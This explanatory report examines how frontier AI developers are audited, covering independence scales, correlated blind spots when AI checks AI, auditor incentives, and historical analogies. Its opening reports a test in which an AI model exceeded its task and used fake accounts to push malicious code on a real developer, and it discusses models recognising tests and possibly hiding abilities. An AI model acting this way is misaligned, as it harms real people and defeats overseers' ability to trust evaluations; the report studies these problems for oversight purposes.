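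A test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard test results can be to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code.

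AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations fit the numbers, so researchers would need to see how the newer models behave when they do not suspect a test.

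Bad results can be ambiguous too. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer, the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes this may attack a target because it thinks the target is imaginary. This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, because the attack rate did not fall when AISI replayed its scenario and explicitly stated that the target was a real, unrelated person.

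Good scores may also come from training to the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks this is hard to detect in the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

### Three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose rating an auditor's independence on three scales, each from 0 to 3, rather than the usual yes or no. They designed the protocol for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and it also applies when another agent does the auditing.

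The first scale measures who controls the auditor. An agent that reviews its own work scores 0, and an auditor with enforceable rights of access who is appointed and paid by an outside party scores 3.

The second measures whether the auditor and the audited system share components, such as the underlying model, the tools or the filters. If Larkfield's agent and the auditor's agent use the same model, a hidden instruction that fools one will tend to fool the other. A complete match scores 0. To score 3, the two must share no learned components, and the auditor must get its data by a separate route.

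The third measures whether anyone could have altered the evidence undetected.

| Grade | What the auditor relies on | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, its operator or the AI provider |
| 1 | Ordinary logs held by the provider | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | Signed logs, with an outside witness to detect later changes | The provider, by inventing a record before signing it |
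| 3 | Records made in secure hardware that proves which software it ran | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who uses the same model as Larkfield and relies on the agent's own account gets 0, despite having the strongest possible mandate. White-box access does not raise the evidence grade either, because an auditor with full access to a record may still be examining one that somebody has changed.

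Taking the lowest score makes sense if a dishonest organisation needs only one weak point. But Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the scales measure different things, so a 2 for control may not be equivalent to a 2 for evidence. The grade also covers only independence and the integrity of the records, so an audit built around the wrong questions could still score 3.

### When both checkers miss the same fault

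Companies already use AI to check AI. When Anthropic looked for further incidents in its 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them and Claude reviewed those for signs of misconduct by Claude. How much such a check adds depends on whether the two systems tend to miss the same things. The chance that both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1 − pA)pB(1 − pB)).

Here pA is the chance that Larkfield's own system misses a fault, and pB is the chance that the auditor's system misses it. The correlation ρ is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults.

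Suppose each misses one fault in ten. The first part of the formula is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.045, so the chance that both miss a fault rises from 1% to 5.5%. The table shows the results for 1,000 faults, of which Larkfield's system misses 100.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both miss | Faults the auditor catches out of Larkfield's 100 misses |
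|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The auditor's system is equally accurate in every row, so testing it by itself would not reveal the difference.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. If every pair of auditors has correlation ρ, then n auditors are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two. In one experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure for audits may differ, but the result suggests that switching to another company's model is only a partial remedy.

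People's blind spots overlap. In an older experiment on software reliability, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. A human auditor who shares no components with the system may still struggle with the same difficult cases as the system does.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what an internal audit team would find if it used an agent from the same model family and ordinary logs. They assume that 90% of the audited agent's misses have a cause that would also defeat the auditing agent, and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Of the faults that the audited agent missed, the auditing agent then catches just under 10%, and the team reports about 5.9%. The audit finds nothing in two of the four kinds of fault they consider, and one of those two is an operator rewriting the log. The calculation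 uses assumed figures to illustrate the problem, which nobody has measured in a working audit.

Anthropic's search found the four known incidents again, which is good evidence that it would have caught similar ones. This is weaker evidence that the search would have caught kinds of misconduct that Claude models tend to overlook.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight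 on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

METR's reviewers agreed that a catastrophe was unlikely, but were much less satisfied with the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight". They began work before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers saw examples that the public version left out. These suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, so a reader of the public version could have been too optimistic even if everything in it was true.

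Limited capability is more reassuring than good intentions, because outsiders can test a released model's abilities. This reassurance would fail if a model were hiding some of its abilities, a possibility Anthropic also lists among the limitations. Limited capability will also stop being reassuring as models improve.

In May, METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion about Anthropic's February report and the risk from models automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on its own tests of the model, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". This can matter in a small survey, because the person who did not answer may be the only one who would have said "yes".

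METR later had more access and disagreed with Anthropic about something more important. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The two autumn reviews covered different risks, so access may not explain the whole difference.

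Some evaluators think clearer claims would help. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Cotra doubts that the field is ready, since companies do not usually make standardised claims and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's report supports both positions. It organises its case about misalignment into eight numbered claims, which gives a reviewer something definite to examine. But in several of them the conclusion is only that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it is hard to say what finding would disprove them.

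### Remedies and their limits

Records made at the time of a decision are the most basic protection. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) comments on the FRONTIER Act and argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. If Larkfield had to record each release decision on the day it was made, the engineer's doubts would be more likely to survive in the record. But staff who expect an auditor to read the minutes may write less in them, or settle the difficult questions before the meeting.

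Signed logs make later changes detectable, particularly if an outsider holds a copy of the fingerprints. But a signature doesn't prove that an entry was true or complete when somebody signed it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. A partial record can still carry a valid signature, so they want each important record to include a note of what it covers, whether the observation finished, and what is missing.

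Unannounced sampling makes it harder for an organisation to prepare its evidence in advance. If 5% of Larkfield's records show a problem, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, whereas 60 records chosen by Larkfield might include none. If only one record in 1,000 shows the problem, the chance falls to about 6%, and the auditor would need roughly 3,000 records to raise it to 95%. The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from, which Anthropic did not have in July. Sampling real conversations is probably the best available check on a model that recognises tests, but it exposes customers' private messages to another reader.

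Interviews can reveal what is missing from the files. An engineer might mention unreported test runs, or a safeguard that nobody had checked for months. But people forget, and they may be afraid to criticise their employer, especially with a manager in the room. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends access to staff and documents as part of a continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. An organisation would find it harder to hide problems for months than during a single visit. Even candid staff can't tell an auditor how a model behaves when it detects no sign of testing, unless they have found a way to observe this.

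## Who the auditors are, who chooses them and who pays

An auditor with evidence of a fault still has to report it. If Larkfield chose the auditor, pays the bill and will decide next year whether to hire the auditor again, the auditor has a reason to describe the fault gently or leave it out.

The organisations that examine leading AI developers differ in their skills and sources of funding. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, Goodfire is a start-up, Accenture is a consulting company with more than 700,000 staff, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. In almost every case, the developer chooses who examines it. The White House accord lets each company hire its own external auditor, and so does the Illinois law that makes audits compulsory from 2028.

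### What an honest report costs the auditor

Let V be the fees an auditor hopes to earn from a client in future, and r the amount by which an adverse report reduces the chance that the client hires the auditor again. Let d be the chance that someone detects a false report, and F the penalty for writing one. Honesty pays if

r × V ≤ d × F.

Suppose an auditor would earn $5 million in future fees if Larkfield rehired it, and the probability of that is 80% after a clean report and 20% after an adverse one. Reporting a fault then costs the auditor an expected 0.6 × $5 million, or $3 million. If the chance of being caught hiding the fault is 5%, the penalty has to be at least $60 million to outweigh this loss. If the chance is 50%, $6 million is enough. Few small evaluators could pay $60 million, so threatening them with larger fines would achieve little unless someone also checked their work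 more often.

A regulator could instead assign auditors at random. Larkfield could then neither reward nor punish its auditor, so r would be zero and honesty would no longer cost the auditor $3 million.

Random assignment does not remove every motive for a false report, because an auditor can still save money by skipping the tests. If that saves $200,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to be at least $4 million to deter this, whoever chose the auditor. Larkfield could also offer the auditor a bribe.

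Audit firms usually reply that their reputation is their main asset, and that nobody would pay for reports from a firm known to slant them. This argument is strong when the people who rely on the report can punish the auditor. For example, an insurer that keeps losing money on companies with clean reports will stop accepting that auditor's work. The argument is much weaker when a law requires the report, because the client may only need a document that satisfies the law, and a reputation for leniency can then attract customers.

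### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the chimney gases and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

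This scheme's rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could ban an auditor for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

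Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For the audit years 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the ordinary system. The other 233, chosen at random, got a new one with four parts:

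- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees on average, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

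Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the ordinary plants, whose auditors had no warning that anyone might check. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with true pollution under both systems.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59% were over it. Auditors tended to invent readings just below the limit, which are less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

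| Measure | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors reported as just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in that range according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings, across all pollutants, falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

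Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest people. The higher fee alone did not make honesty profitable either. The fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, but an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have spent about 26,000 more to take them.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. For organic matter in waste water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues link the dirtiest plants' large share of the reduction to the regulator's habit of keeping its harshest penalties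 for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group make the size of the reduction uncertain. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about honest reporting than about how much cleaner the factories became. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no report under either system, so the experiment also did not increase participation.

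Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so this design cannot show how much each would have achieved alone. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still skip the work if nobody checks it, and an auditor whose work is checked can still gain clients by being lenient if plants choose their auditors.

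The Gujarat experiment would not prove that an AI scheme adopting only central payment would work. The repeat checks would also be harder to copy. A second auditor could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of Larkfield's model, but two honest auditors might interview the same engineers and reach different conclusions about whether managers take safety seriously. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, far more than the number of organisations that can examine a frontier developer in depth.

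### What the United States changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it. An adverse audit report would have put both sums at risk. Together they were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who ran the account depended on it far more than the firm did.

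Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act stops an audit firm from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems, to a public company it audits. This reduces V in the honesty condition. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor instead of the managers, and the partner in charge of the audit has to change every five years. A firm also has to wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief came from that firm's audit team.

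The Act raised d by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a levy, so the audit firms do not fund their own inspectors.

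Inspection has not made careful auditing routine. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Some evidence suggests that inspection helps. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed PCAOB inspections with those whose governments did not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

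The company still chooses and pays its auditor, though a committee now makes the choice. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Inspectors can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from people who worked at the PCAOB or had recently left it. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

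### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would be better.

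Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, but it has ties to Accenture beyond paying for evaluations. According to Stanciuc, Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 Anthropic had announced a commercial partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and the two companies would offer Claude-based services to banks, health companies and governments.

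Because Accenture is a customer of Anthropic, it is not strictly a third-party auditor. A large customer has good reason to want faults found before they cause trouble. But Accenture also earns money by helping its own clients use AI, and a report that discouraged them from using Claude could hurt its sales. A rule modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley might make Accenture choose between evaluating Anthropic and selling services built on Anthropic's models.

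How Accenture pays and promotes the people at Faculty who write the reports matters more than Accenture's size. If their bonuses rise with sales of Claude-based services, that size offers little protection. Accenture could argue that it takes in about $70 billion a year and does not need any one client, but Andersen could have said the same about Enron.

In October, Anthropic set out a principle that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A small evaluator that earned half its income from Anthropic would fail this test. Accenture's case is harder to judge without knowing what the contracts are worth.

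### Evaluators who don't charge

METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fees to lose if it offends a developer. It has, however, accepted free access to models and free computing power. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

METR could still lose access. It can't study Anthropic's unreleased models or internal monitoring unless Anthropic lets it in, and donors may be less interested in an evaluator that no company admits. If METR valued future access at $5 million and an adverse report cut its chance of being let back in by 60 percentage points, reporting honestly would cost it an expected $3 million, the same as in the example of Larkfield's auditor.

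So far, the evidence that access makes METR lenient is weak. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave it far deeper access in October. An evaluator as well known as METR also has some leverage, because people would notice if a company dropped it after a critical report. But METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions about risk while criticising the evidence for them. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that publicly called its models too dangerous to release.

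Donors can also have a stake in the companies being evaluated. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, previously worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then at a charity linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to assess BP and Shell if it were funded by a charity with similar ties to the oil industry.

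The comparison is persuasive about how the arrangement looks, but the direction of any bias is less clear. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring reports, while a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone might prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses such predictions as "crank claims", would presumably worry about both. Evaluators could help readers judge any bias by publishing their major donors' holdings in AI companies.

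### The AEF-1 standard and its critic

People involved in the AI Evaluator Forum responded to that article by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must also disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including certain equity stakes, and complete a checklist, which includes stating whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

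Five days after the first article, Bak-Coleman published a list of loopholes. The employment question doesn't cover someone who left the developer last month, recently finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous four years. AEF-1 also requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. Two American heart associations are stricter about their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the debate but not vote on the recommendations affected.

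These are gaps in the checklist, though AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. Under that duty, an evaluator negotiating for a job with the developer should disclose the negotiations even if no question covers job offers. However, the evaluator decides what is relevant, which is the judgement a conflict of interest is most likely to distort.

Bak-Coleman gives several examples of the loopholes in use, and they are not equally strong.

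During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, and METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. This is still the most worrying of the examples, because a salary and shares in Anthropic could be worth more to one person than any evaluation fee, and readers who know about the talks can't tell whether they affected the report.

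Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and later worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the checklist for that report does not mention the earlier job. The researcher had written about the move publicly, but readers of a risk report shouldn't have to search its contributors' personal websites. A checklist question covering the previous four years would solve the problem.

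A co-author of Transluce's report on how models respond to mental health problems had previously advised OpenAI about AI persuasion. OpenAI also lists this person as a contributor to the safety document for GPT-4o, one of the models Transluce evaluated, which makes the connection closer than past employment alone. Bak-Coleman bases this account on the researcher's website and OpenAI's list of contributors, and does not discuss what Transluce's report disclosed.

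In the Goodfire example, Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and Goodfire now works on OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so a leak of OpenAI's secrets to a rival is a bigger danger than a biased public verdict. The investment was public, so OpenAI could have known about it when it chose Goodfire.

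None of the examples shows that a conflict changed a finding, but Bak-Coleman's argument does not depend on that. In its own policy, METR asks its staff to imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and to consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust" in the assessment. This is a better test than the AEF-1 question. By that standard, job talks with the company under assessment seem a good reason to take someone off the team, while a small consulting contract from years ago may only need a sentence in the report.

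### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Several proposals would loosen the developer's hold on its auditor. They differ mainly in who does the choosing.

| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main remaining pressure on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | The developer | The developer | Fear of losing the client |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | Fear of offending the industry |
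| Clearinghouse | A neutral body | Developers, through fees | Political influence, or developers leaving |
| Insurer | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's wish to sell policies |
| Public inspector | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | Political influence, or hopes of a job in industry |

Tech Policy Press published a plan for a pooled AI Assessment Fund, to which frontier companies would contribute. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. According to the plan, philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is too small and unpredictable to support a field of evaluators. If six developers controlled the fund jointly, an auditor that offended Larkfield would lose much less than under a direct contract. Suppose an adverse report reduced the chance of another contract by 10 percentage points instead of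 60. An honest adverse report would then cost the auditor an expected $500,000, and with a 5% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter dishonesty would fall from $60 million to $10 million.

If the industry's own association ran the fund, it would still be a poor judge of findings that embarrassed every member. If an auditor concluded that no company's safeguards were adequate, all six companies would have a reason to prefer a different auditor the next year. Independent managers and a fixed formula for contributions would help, because a company then couldn't direct the money or withhold it after a bad report.

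The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. This combines the assignment and central payment of auditors in the Gujarat experiment with something like the PCAOB's supervision of audit firms. California's register of AI auditors, by contrast, controls who may sell an audit but lets the buyer choose the auditor.

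The Federation argues for private auditors under federal supervision partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to expose independent agencies to more partisan influence. The clearinghouse would face the same influence. An official could send a favoured company a lenient auditor, unless the clearinghouse chose at random from auditors with the right skills. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because companies that expect a bad report can stay out. It would work better alongside a law that makes audits compulsory.

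Insurers have an unusually good reason to want accurate inspections, because they pay when an inspection misses something. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. But an insurer cares only about losses that its policy covers. If Larkfield's policy pays at most $1 billion and a model could cause $100 billion of damage, the insurer would pay only 1% of the worst-case loss and has little financial reason to investigate damage above its limit. Harm that no court would make Larkfield pay for doesn't affect the premium.

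Public inspectors don't need the goodwill of the company they inspect to keep their jobs. Bak-Coleman sees the resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations as the model for embedded AI evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but those companies can't choose their inspectors. Inspectors can stay at one site for at most seven years, which limits how close they become to its staff. This suggests that industry money does less harm when the company has no say over who inspects it or how much it pays.

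### Too few people who can do it

Any of these schemes would need auditors who understand frontier model training but don't already work for a developer. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because few organisations could take its place. Random assignment would make little difference if only two evaluators were qualified, particularly if one specialised in biology and the other in cybersecurity.

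Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also worsen the shortage. Suppose 200 people could lead a frontier AI audit, and 120 of them have worked for one of six developers in the past four years, 20 at each. Excluding all 120 would leave 80 people, while only barring people from auditing their own former employer would leave 180 for any one audit. The narrower rule gives less protection, since a former OpenAI employee might want to see Anthropic do badly, but it seems better while experts are scarce. It should probably also bar people from auditing a developer they are negotiating a job with, since they could postpone the talks until the report is out and still do the audit.

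Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Evaluators will become more attractive targets as they gain access to several developers' secrets, and a small nonprofit will find it harder to pay for strong security than Accenture or a government will.

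*Public vs Private Bodies*, which Merlin Stein and colleagues presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, compares nine auditing regimes in other industries and considers which work governments should do themselves. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical audits of advanced models, especially audits that require grey-box or white-box access. Their reasons are that the risks are large, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to check. They think private auditors under public supervision may be more efficient at examining governance and security, and at black-box testing.

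This division of work suits the honesty condition fairly well. Public staff do the white-box tests, where outsiders would find a false report hardest to detect because hardly anyone else could repeat the tests. The division also keeps the most valuable secrets away from firms that may want a rival developer as their next client.

Public auditors are hard to staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of people for this work, as in nuclear safety, and AI companies can offer most of them far higher pay. New York City ran into this problem when it gave an agency the duty of overseeing hiring tools without the experts to do it. The UK AI Security Institute is a more encouraging example, since its researchers caught Claude Mythos 5 using fake accounts against a real software developer. But the Institute tests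 unreleased models by agreement with the companies that develop them, so its access depends partly on those companies.

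## What happens after an audit finds a problem

Suppose Larkfield's auditor has confirmed that the model helps with a break-in when a user splits the request into small steps, and has told the company so plainly. Somebody still has to treat the finding as a breach, make Larkfield fix the fault and check that the fix worked.

### From a finding to a repair

An audit finding can show a breach only if there is a standard to compare it with. If Larkfield promised the hospital group that its model refuses at least 99% of hacking requests, including requests spread over several messages, and the auditor finds that the model refuses 60%, Larkfield has broken its promise. If Larkfield promised only "robust safeguards", its lawyers can reply that no safeguard is perfect.

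The report also has to reach a named person who can change or withdraw the model, rather than a safety team that can't delay a release. Outsiders who have no contract with the developer may find a fault and have nobody to report it to. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends that AI developers set up programmes for receiving reports of flaws, as software companies do for security holes, and protect the people who send them.

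The recipient should then have to respond by a set date. Larkfield may have a good reason to reject the finding, such as the auditor having tested an old version, but it should have to give that reason in writing. The repair needs its own deadline, because a company can promptly promise a repair and never finish it.

An auditor checking a repair needs to do more than repeat the original tests. Suppose the model complied with 40 of the auditor's 100 test requests before the repair and with 2 of the same 100 afterwards. Larkfield may have trained it on those 100, so the auditor should also try new ones. The repair may also have made the model refuse requests from the hospital's own security staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company document what it did and why, and send the record to the verifier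 and to the public body that supervises verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system, including for side effects of the repair.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test their models both before and after adding safety measures. If Larkfield disclosed only that its model now complies with 2% of hacking requests, readers couldn't tell whether the safeguard works or the model was never good at hacking.

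Finally, ignoring the finding has to cost more than acting on it. If Larkfield earns $2 million a week from the model and would have to take it off sale for three weeks to repair it, the repair costs $6 million in lost sales. A $1 million fine wouldn't persuade the company to make the repair, but an order to withdraw the model until it is repaired would, because Larkfield would then gain nothing by waiting.

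### When there is no agreed standard

Without a standard to judge it against, an audit finding is only the auditor's opinion, which the company can counter with its own. New York City's law on hiring tools sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor one and still comply.

When a law doesn't define a requirement precisely, auditors sometimes use the company's own definition. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). When the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, it copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's definitions where there were any. The law requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. Under its contract, EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation", and Holznagel found no instance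 of EY calling a definition inadequate. An auditor who works like this can establish whether Facebook handles complaints within 72 hours, but can't establish whether 72 hours is fast enough to comply with the law.

Auditors of frontier AI companies will face the same problem in Illinois, where each developer writes the safety framework that its auditor checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored such frameworks against risk management practices. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among its peers would score 54%, so developers could now make promises that are much easier to check.

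Existing formal standards mostly concern management and auditors. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify these systems. According to ISO/IEC (2025), the requirements support the firms' "competence, consistency and reliability". BSI, the UK's national standards body, presents the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers.

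A certificate of this kind could show the hospital group that Larkfield has a procedure for handling reports of faults, and that a competent firm has examined it. This is useful because a company without such a procedure will probably lose some reports. But Larkfield could hold the certificate while selling a model whose safeguard against hacking requests is broken. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, likewise covers how an evaluation is conducted and sets no minimum level of safety.

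An industry body might eventually set a standard. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them, and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI would set a standard and penalise companies that failed to meet it, though the companies it judged would have a large say in how strict it was.

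### How often AI companies respond in public

The most thorough count of what happens to adverse findings about frontier AI is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

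Casper and colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that the finding was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Using the developers' own frameworks makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as outsiders' concerns. Of the 211, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

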